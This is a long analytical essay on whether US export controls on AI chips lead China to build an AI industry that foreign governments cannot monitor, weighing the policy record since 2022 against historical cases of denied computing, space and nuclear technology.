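# Do Export Controls on AI Chips Create Independent AI Programmes Beyond Outside Oversight?

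## What compute export controls restrict, and the claim that they backfire

Compute export controls limit which countries and companies may obtain the hardware that provides processing power, or "compute", for artificial intelligence. The United States has applied such controls to China since October 2022. They cover AI chips, the memory and machines used to make them and, since November 2026, the renting of chips in other countries. The US government's stated aim is to slow Chinese AI that could serve military and intelligence purposes. Some critics argue that the controls push China to build an AI industry without foreign parts, which outsiders could neither observe nor influence. If they are right, the controls make a dangerous technology harder to monitor and any future agreement on AI safety harder to verify.

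### Why AI depends on a handful of suppliers

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, which are close to random when training begins. The computer repeatedly runs data through the model, measures the error in the output, and slightly adjusts the numbers to reduce that error. Almost all of this is multiplication and addition, so researchers measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP.

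A useful marker for a large training run is 10²⁶ operations. A short-lived American rule would have restricted the export of models trained with more than that, according to *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a report by the Congressional Research Service, the US Congress's research office. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so a single H100 would need about 3,200 years. About 13,000 of them could finish in three months at that speed, but a real run would need more because chips rarely reach their theoretical peak. The speed of the chips' memory and of the links between them also matters, because the chips constantly exchange partial results.

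Few companies can supply any of this. Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD design chips but own no factories, so a foundry makes them, usually Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). To run at full speed, an AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory that sits beside the processor. HBM comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Foundries print the circuits with lithography machines, and the Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet light.

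China has its own firms at most of these stages. Huawei designs the Ascend AI chips, SMIC is a foundry, and Changxin Memory Technologies leads the Chinese effort on HBM. But a good chip design is of little use without a foundry that can make it and memory fast enough for it, so a country that wants to stop importing has to get every stage working.

The small number of suppliers also gives American law its reach. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US government claims authority over items made abroad if American technology, software or equipment were used to make them. It applied the rule to Huawei's chip suppliers in 2020 and has since widened it.

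### The controls since 2022

The current series of rules began on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, required a licence to export Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, and machines for making advanced chips, to China. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips and so fell just outside the limits. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

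A year later BIS closed that gap with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The amended rules look at a chip's total processing performance (TPP) and its performance density, which is roughly the same quantity per unit of chip area. TPP is the peak number of operations a second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers. For the H100 that gives

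989 × 16 = 15,824.

Total processing performance (TPP) includes bit length because a chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and 1,979 × 8 gives almost the same TPP as the 16-bit calculation.

An analyst can add up a mixed stock of chips by dividing each chip's TPP by 15,824, which converts it to H100-equivalents. The unit is crude because TPP doesn't measure memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor as the H100 with more and faster memory, but counts as exactly one H100. Nvidia exploited this kind of difference in its next chip for China, the H20, which had fewer processing cores but fast memory, making it suited to running finished models.

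In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its controls to components. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to all of China, along with equipment for advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor. At the same time, BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List, its list of foreign parties that can receive certain American goods only under licence.

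The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have made the system global. The United States and 18 partner countries could have traded advanced chips freely. Most other countries would have faced licensing and limits on the total computing power they could import, and the bureau would have refused sales to China, Russia and North Korea by default. The Biden administration issued the rule in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it.

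Policy on individual chips then went back and forth. US officials told Nvidia in April 2025 that it needed a licence for the H20, according to Caixin Global (2025); the Congressional Research Service's table dates this to May. BIS granted a licence in July, and in August the US government set terms under which it would take 15% of the proceeds. By then Chinese officials had become wary of the chip. China's internet regulator raised security concerns about it, and Beijing reportedly barred Chinese firms from buying it, according to Energy Daily.

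In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 in return for a 25% payment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), the chips travel from Taiwan to the United States for a security review, and the government collects the payment there as an import tariff. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the other conditions. BIS would consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Shipments to China could not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States, an American laboratory had to test the chips, and the applicant had to list any remote users in China and several other countries.

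Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November 2026 that the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of chips to China under licence, but that shipments had stopped (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Nvidia left Chinese data-centre sales out of its next forecast (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026).

The newest rule covers rented computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held in advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore train a model in Malaysia on chips that nobody could legally ship to it. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force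 since 19 November 2026, ends most of that freedom. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts to users are exempt.

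Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, gives the threshold for "significant" as 12,000,000 TPP, counted across data centres that work as one. In H100s that is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 760.

This is a low bar. At full theoretical speed, 760 H100s would take more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

The same rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American. It also tightens the duties of foundries, which already had to presume that an advanced processor was a restricted data-centre chip until someone showed otherwise. Designers in China now have fewer ways to show this. According to the Congressional Research Service, Huawei had earlier used other design firms as go-betweens to get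 its Ascend chips made at TSMC. TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers within days, which could affect chips for phones, televisions and cars (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*).

China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, in a statement published in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). But by 25 November, Beijing had extended a pause on its own curbs on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony, and was waiting to see how strictly US officials would enforce the rule, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

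The controls limited China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment but never ended it completely. Chinese buyers had enough warning of new rules to stockpile, and chipmakers kept releasing permitted chips that fell just under each limit. As of September 2025, BIS had still not put Changxin on the Entity List, so the company could go on buying American equipment. Claims that the controls caused a Chinese success or failure are therefore about a policy that had gaps and changed almost every year.

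### The argument that the controls backfire

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, warned in September 2025 that American curbs and Beijing's own policies would together fuel the rise of China's chip industry. Energy Daily quoted him as saying that Chinese firms were "nanoseconds behind us". Huang had a commercial reason to want the Chinese market open, though that doesn't make his prediction wrong.

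The prediction is about competition, however. A strong Chinese chip industry could cost Nvidia a great deal of money without being any harder to monitor. To get from there to the worry about oversight, all five of these have to be true:

1. Denial causes substitution. Chinese firms and the Chinese state respond to lost imports by making replacements at home, and not mainly by smuggling, by renting chips abroad or by doing without.
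2. Substitution comes sooner than it would have come anyway.
3. The substitutes suffice for frontier AI. They are good enough, and China can make enough of them, to train models close to the best in the world.
4. The result is independent. The chips, software and data centres keep working and growing without foreign machines, memory or spare parts.
5. Outsiders find an independent AI programme harder to oversee than a dependent one.

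People who make the argument often show that China is building its own chips and take the remaining steps for granted, though they aren't obvious. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give the whole argument about a one-in-three chance. Most of the steps can also be partly true. For example, China might get two years ahead of its own schedule and still depend on imported memory.

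The claim about timing is the hardest to settle because nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls. China adopted a national semiconductor policy in 2014, eight years before the October 2022 rule, with the goal of a world-leading industry in every part of the supply chain by 2030. The controls therefore can't have started China's drive to replace foreign suppliers, though they may have affected its pace.

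Defenders and critics of the controls can both cite the trade in chipmaking equipment. According to the Congressional Research Service, American exports of this equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, then fell to $4.2 billion in 2024, excluding sales through other countries. Defenders can argue that China was already quickly building a domestic industry with American tools, and that the controls took some of those tools away. Critics can argue that this industry was becoming dependent on American suppliers until the controls gave it a reason to end that dependence.

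### The case for the controls

The designers of the policy expected China to try to make its own chips. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, written by former Pentagon AI official Gregory Allen and published by the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies three aims behind the 2022 and 2023 rules: to cut China off from advanced AI chips, to prevent it from "obtaining or domestically producing alternatives", and to limit the damage to American firms by leaving sales of weaker chips open. The restrictions on lithography and memory serve the second aim. The defenders' main answer is therefore that even if the controls make China want substitutes more, it can't produce them without the necessary machines.

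Defenders of the controls also doubt that selling chips would have kept China dependent for long. Chinese policy already sought self-reliance, and the Congressional Research Service notes that Beijing restricts foreign firms' access to its market as Chinese firms become able to compete. On this view, Nvidia would have kept its Chinese customers only until Huawei could supply them, and in the meantime American chips would have made Chinese AI stronger. When the United States reopened sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025, Beijing reportedly told Chinese companies not to buy it, which fits this view.

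Critics can reasonably reply that Beijing refused the H20 after nearly three years of controls. A government whose supply has been cut off may well turn down the next offer, so the refusal may itself be an effect of the policy. The episode is good evidence that lifting the controls now would not simply restore the old dependence, but much weaker evidence on whether imposing them in 2022 was a mistake.

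Even if all five steps are true, the controls can still be defended on the grounds that a Chinese programme with less computing power may be less dangerous than a larger one that is easier to see. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, emphasised this kind of benefit when he welcomed the November 2026 rule. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he called it a way to protect "America's lead in the AI race". How much lost visibility a given delay justifies depends on what people do with the time, which chip statistics don't measure.

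### What outsiders can see

"Oversight" here means the ability of people outside a country to know what AI it is developing and to affect that development. They can do this in three different ways, and a Chinese supply chain would not affect all three equally.

Supplier records are the source of oversight most directly at risk if buyers switch to Chinese chips. A company that sells chips knows who bought them, and its government can demand those records. American authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. A month later Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and Commerce agents inspected its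 sites together with Singapore police. None of this would have been possible if the chips had come from Huawei. But the inquiry took more than a year, and it looked at sites where a friendly government could help. BIS has had trouble inspecting licensed buyers in China itself.

Sales records also show where chips went, but very little about what anyone trained on them. The controls produce more informative records, because the January 2026 rule requires applicants to name remote users and the November rule requires overseas data centres to identify theirs. Under free trade, Nvidia would still have invoices but no legal duty to ask its customers for this information. Critics who compare a hidden Chinese programme with a transparent one that runs on American chips therefore assume more transparency than free trade would bring.

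Intelligence means information that a state gathers without the other side's consent, from satellite images, intercepted communications or human sources. It doesn't require a foreign supplier, though analysts can use a supplier's records to work out where to look. Large data centres are visible whoever made their chips, because they need land, power and cooling. Chip factories are visible too, but seeing a factory isn't enough to know how many working chips it produces.

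Under agreed inspection, two governments would set limits on AI development and let each other, or a third party, check that both comply. Inspectors would probably want to start from a count of existing chips. An American supplier's sales figures would help with that count, but if the supply chain were entirely Chinese, inspectors would have to rely on Chinese declarations and whatever they could check on site.

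An AI programme beyond outside oversight can still be regulated by its own government. A Chinese laboratory that runs entirely on Huawei chips is subject to Chinese law, and the Chinese government may know a great deal about it. But foreign governments learn what Chinese regulators know only if Beijing chooses to tell them.

### Which evidence bears on which step

No single body of evidence covers the whole argument. Studies of firms come closest to showing what would have happened without controls, because researchers can compare companies that lost access to a technology with similar ones that did not. Chip counts and model scores measure only China's actual progress, so they cannot show how far it would have come otherwise.

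| Evidence | What it can test | What it cannot settle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Histories of technology denied to other states | Whether denial led to home-made replacements, and whether those were good enough | Whether AI chips are easier or harder to replace |
| Histories of nuclear programmes | Whether programmes without foreign suppliers escaped notice | Whether data centres are as easy to hide |
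| Statistical studies of firms under trade denial | Whether denied firms invest or innovate more than similar firms | Whether extra effort yields frontier AI chips |
| Counts of AI chips made in China | How far substitution has gone, and what foreign parts it still needs | What output would have been without the controls |
| Estimates of smuggled and rented computing power | Whether firms get around the controls instead of replacing imports | Exact amounts, since the sellers hide them |
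| Measurements of how far Chinese models trail American ones | Whether China's total computing power suffices for near-frontier AI | Which chips made a model possible |
| Research on training efficiency | How far better methods make up for fewer or weaker chips | Whether the controls prompted those methods |
| Engineering studies of verification | Whether inspectors could detect chips from a domestic supply chain | Whether Beijing would let them in |
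| The record of negotiations | Whether dependence on foreign chips has won concessions | What a future government would accept |

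## Case histories of computing and space technology denied to rival states

Governments refused to sell computers and rocket technology to their rivals long before AI chips existed, and several of those rivals built replacements. These cases give some idea of how long substitution takes and how good the replacements are, and a few also show whether outsiders could still follow the work. The closest precedent is Chinese supercomputing. The United States refused to sell China processors, and China's fastest machines later disappeared from the public rankings.

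### The Intel refusal and China's own processors

A supercomputer links thousands of processors to work on one problem, such as a weather forecast or the simulation of a nuclear explosion. Engineers measure its speed in petaflops (10¹⁵ operations a second) or exaflops (10¹⁸), usually on 64-bit numbers. Since 1993 the TOP500 project has ranked the fastest machines, now every June and November. Operators who choose to enter run Linpack, a test that solves a very large system of linear equations, and submit the result.

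In 2014 the world's fastest supercomputer was Tianhe-2 in Guangzhou, built by China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) with Intel processors. The plan for 2015 was to double its peak speed to 110 petaflops with more Intel parts, according to TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel With a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China* (2015). But in August 2014 the US Commerce Department told Intel it needed a licence for such sales. Intel confirmed to The Register (2015) that it applied and was refused. In February 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) added NUDT and three national supercomputing centres to the list of restricted buyers. The bureau said Tianhe-2 and an older machine were probably used for "nuclear explosive activities".

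Sixteen months later, another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight in Wuxi, became the world's top-ranked supercomputer. It reached 93 petaflops with 40,960 processors, all designed and built in China according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2016). People who think that denial backfires often cite this machine, arguing that China had better chips of its own within two years of Washington withholding American ones.

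The dates don't support that story. TaihuLight's developer, a state research centre called NRCPC, had been working on its ShenWei processors for years, and its 2011 BlueLight supercomputer already ran on the third generation of them, according to TOP500's *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93 Petaflop Machine*. That chip performed about 0.14 trillion operations a second and TaihuLight's performed about 3.06 trillion, a 22-fold improvement in five years. It is very unlikely that NRCPC designed the new processor, had tens of thousands made and assembled the computer in the sixteen months after the listing. The goal also predated the listing. Yutong Lu of NUDT said that China had planned to build a 100-petaflop machine by the end of its five-year plan in 2015 (insideHPC's *Feds Restrict Intel Processors in China* (2015)).

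Neither NRCPC nor the Wuxi centre was on the 2015 list, which is a further problem with the story. NUDT was the organisation that lost its supplier, so its experience is a better test. It replaced Intel's accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic, with its own Matrix-2000, but kept the Intel main processors it already had. The upgraded Tianhe-2A appeared in the June 2018 ranking, roughly three years later than planned, with a peak of about 101 petaflops, a little short of the planned speed. NUDT had presented its accelerator in July 2015, which suggests that some of the design work predated the refusal as well.

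NUDT used substitutes, but the Bureau of Industry and Security also accused it, in *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), of continuing to procure goods under another name, Hunan Guofang Keji University, through four addresses that were not on the list.

TOP500's co-founder Jack Dongarra concluded from the Wuxi centre's answers that the Chinese ShenWei processors did not derive from the Alpha, an American design of the 1990s, though some observers suspected they did (The Next Platform's *A Look Inside China's Chart-Topping New Supercomputer*). TaihuLight performed excellently on Linpack but moved data slowly. On HPCG, a test closer to ordinary scientific programs, it reached only 0.3% of its theoretical peak, according to Dongarra's *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026). The later American machines Frontier and El Capitan reached 0.6 to 0.7%, and Japan's Fugaku 2.8%.

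LineShine, the Shenzhen machine that returned China to first place in June 2026, is stronger evidence of substitution under pressure. Dongarra reports that its developers started on the hardware in 2023, two years after the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021) named the Shenzhen centre. LineShine reached 2.198 exaflops on Linpack, against 1.809 for El Capitan, and also came first on HPCG. Xinhua's *Tech curbs fail to stop China's supercomputing rise* (2026), a commentary from the Chinese state news agency, credits American sanctions with much of this success.

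LineShine is less impressive as an AI machine. On a test that uses shorter numbers and resembles AI training more closely, it came fourth with 7.92 exaflops, less than half of El Capitan's 16.7 (TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026)). Its theoretical peak on 16-bit numbers is about 11 exaflops, equivalent to 11,000 H100s. Even at that speed, which it could never sustain in practice, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take three and a half months.

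The claim that LineShine is entirely Chinese also rests largely on Chinese statements. Dongarra notes that nobody has disclosed who made the processor or by what process. According to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*, analysts have attributed the design to Huawei, but no one has documented which factory made the chip. The chip uses high-bandwidth memory, one of the hardest components for China to make.

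### Why China's fastest machines left the public list

China continued to disclose information about its supercomputers after losing access to Intel's processors. The following year, it entered TaihuLight in the rankings and released details of the design. In October 2018, Chinese state media announced the last of three prototypes for exascale machines, which are capable of at least one exaflop (Feldman, 2018, *China Reveals Third Exascale Prototype*). By November 2019, the rankings included 227 Chinese systems and 118 American ones, according to the South China Morning Post's *China expands its share of fastest supercomputers* (2019).

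The first sign of a change came in June 2019. Chinese officials had held back new Sugon machines to avoid worsening trade tensions with Washington, according to unnamed sources in the South China Morning Post's *China ‘has decided not to fan the flames on supercomputing rivalry’*. The machines reportedly ran at more than 200 petaflops, compared with 148.6 for the listed leader. Days later the US government blacklisted Sugon anyway, along with an institute in Wuxi, and described the two and NUDT as the leaders of China's exascale effort.

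China did complete exascale machines. The first, Sunway OceanLight, reportedly sustained 1.05 exaflops on the Linpack benchmark in March 2021, which would have made it the fastest computer in the world. In April the United States blacklisted seven more organisations, including the Wuxi centre and the chip designers Phytium and Sunway Microelectronics. Neither OceanLight nor a second machine, Tianhe-3, ever appeared in the international rankings. DatacenterDynamics' *China publishes list of its most powerful supercomputers* found that even this Chinese list left out the country's exascale systems.

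Accounts differ on when Chinese submissions to the TOP500 stopped. Tom's Hardware dates the end for the fastest systems to about 2021, while Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) dates the general halt to 2023. The number of Chinese systems on the list fell gradually because an old machine stays on it until 500 faster ones displace it. The number fell from 173 in mid-2022 to 18 in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

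Several people close to the matter blame American policy. A Chinese scientist told a reporter in 2022 that submissions had "halted indefinitely" because of trade frictions (South China Morning Post's *China’s supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*). Dongarra has said for years that Chinese researchers told him they were not allowed to submit. *Supercomputing becoming a 'covert war?'* (2024), an editorial in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, argued that companies that rank highly risk being put on the American blacklist. The scientist was anonymous and the newspaper had a strong motive to blame Washington, but their explanation fits the timing.

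China's supercomputing centres seem to have become secretive while they still depended on foreign suppliers, whereas the backfire argument blames lost visibility on independence from those suppliers. Phytium designed its own chips but relied on TSMC to make them, and TSMC reportedly stopped taking its orders after the 2021 listing. In Ling's *US guru says China's supercomputer power may exceed all countries*, Dongarra speculated that a Chinese machine ranked number one might provoke Washington into cutting off still more technology. A programme that no longer needed that technology would have less reason to hide.

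LineShine's entry is consistent with this. China submitted the machine even though the controls were much tighter in 2026 than in 2021. One plausible reason is that it contained nothing the United States could easily withhold. But a country may publicise one machine and keep quiet about others. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) describes LineShine and also reports results from a second Chinese exascale machine, CNIS. CNIS has 45,056 accelerators, which makes it closer in design to an AI data centre, and it was not among the exascale systems in the June 2026 ranking.

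Some Chinese systems would probably have been left off the list even without any denial. Most big American cloud companies don't enter their AI systems either, though they have not been denied chips. Jimmy Goodrich, a technology policy researcher at the University of California, told Reuters that LineShine would not make the top five if they did. Chinese internet companies may likewise have seen little benefit in taking part. Military secrecy is another possible cause, since the US government says that the People's Liberation Army owns the Wuxi institute, but it doesn't explain the timing, because China willingly publicised TaihuLight.

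American policy probably explains most of the silence about the flagship machines, where the testimony and the dates agree, but less of the fall from 227 systems to 18. The step that mattered was blacklisting the organisations that built the best machines, rather than refusing them Intel processors, which had happened four years before anyone withheld a machine.

Outsiders didn't lose sight of the programme completely. Chinese scientists still wanted to publish, and readers of their papers could work out a good deal. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) reports that the new Sunway machine has 102,400 nodes with a peak of 13.824 teraflops (trillion operations a second) each, which gives

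102,400 × 13.824 teraflops ≈ 1.42 exaflops.

That is close to the peak of about 1.3 exaflops leaked years earlier. Ten months before LineShine entered the rankings, the same paper described a small pilot system with LineShine's processor.

Outsiders could no longer count the machines or reliably measure their speed. Academics had to search research papers for clues and press Chinese colleagues at conferences (Woo (2024), in *The US-China Supercomputer Rivalry*). The US government also lost what it could learn from an American supplier. In 2014 American officials knew the customer and the projects before Intel had shipped the parts, but in 2026 even the best-informed foreign expert could not name the manufacturer of LineShine's processor. An AI company that treats its hardware as a trade secret would reveal less than the Chinese scientists did.

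### Soviet copies of IBM computers

The oldest large case is the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc. The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949, and until 1994 it restricted sales of strategic goods, including powerful computers.

Soviet engineers had built their first computer by 1951, and their BESM-6, in production from 1968, could do about a million operations a second. But Soviet factories made several incompatible types of computer, each with little software. IBM had solved this problem with System/360, a family of large and small machines that could all run the same programs. IBM announced the family in 1964 and delivered the first machines in 1965. At the end of 1967 the Soviet leadership decided to copy System/360, and the first copies, which the Soviet bloc called the Unified System or Ryad, went into production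 around 1972.

CoCom was only part of the reason the Soviet bloc copied IBM's computers. Some Soviet specialists preferred a partnership with ICL, a British manufacturer that was willing to cooperate. The great attraction of copying IBM was its software, which the bloc could obtain and use without paying.

Ryad was good enough for factories and ministries, but it was less reliable than the IBM System/360 it copied and had poorer disk drives. By the time it appeared, IBM had moved on to System/370, so the Soviet bloc copied that too. The bloc now made its own hardware but waited for IBM to design each new generation. Smuggling also continued. In 1983 Swedish and West German customs officers seized parts of an American VAX computer bound for the Soviet Union.

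Western analysts could follow the Ryad programme fairly easily, partly because they already knew the machines it copied. The bloc exhibited the computers publicly in Moscow in 1973, and two American researchers, N. C. Davis and Seymour Goodman, published a detailed survey of them in 1978. Soviet military computers were much harder to study, but the Soviet Union would surely have kept those secret under free trade as well.

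CoCom also made exceptions that brought more visibility than either free trade or a complete ban. It sometimes let a Western company sell a large computer on condition that the company's staff could keep visiting the site to check how the buyer used it. ICL supplied two machines to a Soviet physics institute at Serpukhov on such terms in the early 1970s. The buyer accepted the visits because it wanted a computer it could not get at home, so the arrangement would have lost its appeal as soon as Soviet machines were good enough.

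### India's supercomputer and its rocket engine

In the mid-1980s India wanted American supercomputers from Cray. The US government was worried about nuclear and missile research, so it refused the model India requested but allowed a smaller one for weather forecasting, with restrictions on its use. In 1988 the Indian government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) and gave it three years to produce an alternative.

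C-DAC met the deadline with the PARAM 8000, unveiled in 1991. Its peak speed was about a billion operations a second, higher than that of the Cray India had bought. This comparison makes PARAM look better than it was, because programmers had to divide each problem among many slow processors, and much scientific software of the time was not written for that. India also had a head start, as its National Aerospace Laboratories had been running a parallel computer called Flosolver since 1986.

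But PARAM's processors came from Inmos, a British company, and a later model, the PARAM 10000 of 1998, used American ones from Sun Microsystems. India built the computers itself but still imported the processors, which were the difficult part. It could do this because the United States had restricted whole supercomputers while the chips inside them remained widely available. China can't do the same, because today's controls cover the chips themselves.

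The cryogenic rocket engine took much longer. It burns liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, which lets a rocket carry heavier satellites into high orbits but requires pumps and valves that work at extremely low temperatures. In January 1991 the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) agreed to buy the engines and the know-how to make them from the Soviet agency Glavkosmos. The United States objected that this would help India build missiles, and in May 1992 it imposed two years of sanctions on both organisations. In 1993 Russia gave way and agreed to sell India only finished engines, without the know-how.

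ISRO started its own cryogenic engine programme in 1994. The first rocket with an Indian cryogenic engine failed in April 2010, and the first success came in January 2014, almost 22 years after the sanctions. The engine was closely related to the Russian design. In the meantime India flew its rockets with Russian engines, which probably made the Indian engine less urgent.

This is one of the few cases where it is reasonably clear what would have happened without sanctions. India had a signed contract for the technology, so it would probably have been making Russian-designed engines in the 1990s. The sanctions took away India's quickest route to the independence it already wanted, and it then spent two decades on a slower one. Defenders of the chip controls make a similar argument about the American tools that Chinese chipmakers lost.

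Neither Indian programme became secret. C-DAC advertised its computers and exported some, and ISRO reported its failures as well as its successes. India gained prestige from both programmes and had little reason to fear that publicity would bring new sanctions.

### Satellites without American parts

In the late 1990s Congress learned that two American satellite makers had helped Chinese engineers investigate failed rocket launches. It passed a law that classed commercial communications satellites as munitions from March 1999. A single controlled American component then brought a satellite built in Europe under US rules, and the US government would not allow such a satellite to be launched on a Chinese rocket.

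This time a company in an allied country produced the substitute. Alcatel Space, now part of the Franco-Italian manufacturer Thales Alenia Space, already made complete satellites, so it only had to find other suppliers for the American components. It advertised the resulting satellites as free of US restrictions. In 2007 a Chinese rocket launched one of them, Chinasat 6B, for a Chinese operator.

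The European satellites were less independent than advertised. They contained some of the controlled electronics that an American supplier, Aeroflex, had sold as unrestricted. Aeroflex agreed in 2013 to pay $8 million to settle charges over its exports, and Thales Alenia dropped the product line. In 2014 the United States moved most commercial satellites back to ordinary export rules but kept the ban on sales to China.

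The episode is a reason to be cautious about claims of independence in general, because a modern satellite has thousands of parts and its own manufacturer was wrong about where some of them came from. Outsiders could watch these satellites in orbit regardless of who had built them, so the case provides little evidence about lost visibility. It is more relevant to the Dutch, Japanese and South Korean firms in the chip supply chain, which might remove American parts from their products to keep Chinese customers.

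### How the cases compare

| Case | What the denial covered | Earlier work | Time to a substitute | Quality | Visibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tianhe-2 upgrade, China | Intel processors, 2014–15 | Probably some work on an accelerator | About 3 years after the planned date | Slightly below plan; kept older Intel chips | Public until about 2019–21, then mostly through research papers |
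| Ryad, Soviet bloc | Powerful Western computers, from 1949 | Several Soviet computer families | About 5 years from the decision to copy | Usable, about 7 years behind IBM | Good for civilian machines |
| PARAM, India | Larger Cray computers, mid-1980s | Flosolver, 1986 | 3 years | High peak speed, but foreign chips | Open |
| Cryogenic engine, India | Russian know-how, 1992–93 | Little beyond early studies | Almost 22 years | Similar to the Russian engine | Open |
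| European satellites for China | US satellite parts, from 1999 | A complete satellite industry | About 8 years | Competitive, but not free of US parts | Little affected |

TaihuLight has no row because the 2015 denial didn't apply to its builders.

All five efforts eventually produced working technology. The quick ones drew on existing expertise or on parts that were still for sale. The cryogenic engine took about seven times as long as PARAM because India had to learn most of the technology itself. Building an AI chip industry is more like building the engine, since it involves many difficult stages, but it also requires production in volume. LineShine needed about 45,000 processors, and a government can afford that many even if the factory discards most of what it makes. Equipping a whole AI industry this way is much harder.

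Secrecy followed denial in only one of the five cases, after successful organisations were blacklisted. One case is hardly enough to establish a general rule, but this one involves the same two countries as the AI chip controls and the technology closest to AI chips.

### The limits of case histories

These cases are well known because each country built a replacement for the technology it was denied. Countries that gave up, waited or bought a weaker product left little to write about. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the US government also delayed sales of powerful computers to Israel and Brazil, and no famous home-made supercomputer resulted. Nobody has a full list of such refusals, so the five successes could be most of the cases or a small fraction of them.

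The same bias affects which parts of a case people remember. TaihuLight is much better known than Tianhe-2A, although Tianhe-2A was the machine that the Intel refusal delayed. Both sides also have reasons to exaggerate the effect of denial. Chinese and Indian officials like to describe their programmes as triumphs over foreign sanctions, and American companies that want to sell abroad readily repeat the story.

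Except for the cryogenic engine, there is no good way to tell what would have happened without the denial. China was already designing processors before 2015 and might have replaced Intel's a few years later anyway, or might have kept buying them for as long as they were better. A single history can't show which would have happened. It can show that substitution is possible and rule out some bad explanations, such as the idea that the Intel refusal produced TaihuLight, but it can't show how often denial speeds up substitution or by how much.

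## Case histories of nuclear programmes that went out of sight

Only one of the computing and space programmes that lost foreign suppliers became secretive, but nuclear history has many more secret programmes. Iraq's is the best known. After losing a French reactor that inspectors could visit, Iraq built a larger programme that inspectors did not know about. But a government has reason to hide work on nuclear weapons whether or not anyone refuses to sell it equipment. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, forbids all but five of its members to have such weapons, and nearly every country has joined. Secrecy may therefore come from the ban on the weapon rather than from the denial of technology.

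The hardest step in building a bomb is producing the explosive material, according to Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*. A state can make plutonium in a reactor or enrich uranium, which means raising its share of the isotope uranium-235. Reactors are large and give off a lot of heat, while an enrichment plant can look like an ordinary factory.

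### Iraq after the Osirak raid

Iraq bought the Osirak reactor from France in 1976 and said it was for research. According to the Modern War Institute, Israel was convinced that the reactor supported a secret weapons programme. Israeli aircraft destroyed it in June 1981, before it had started running.

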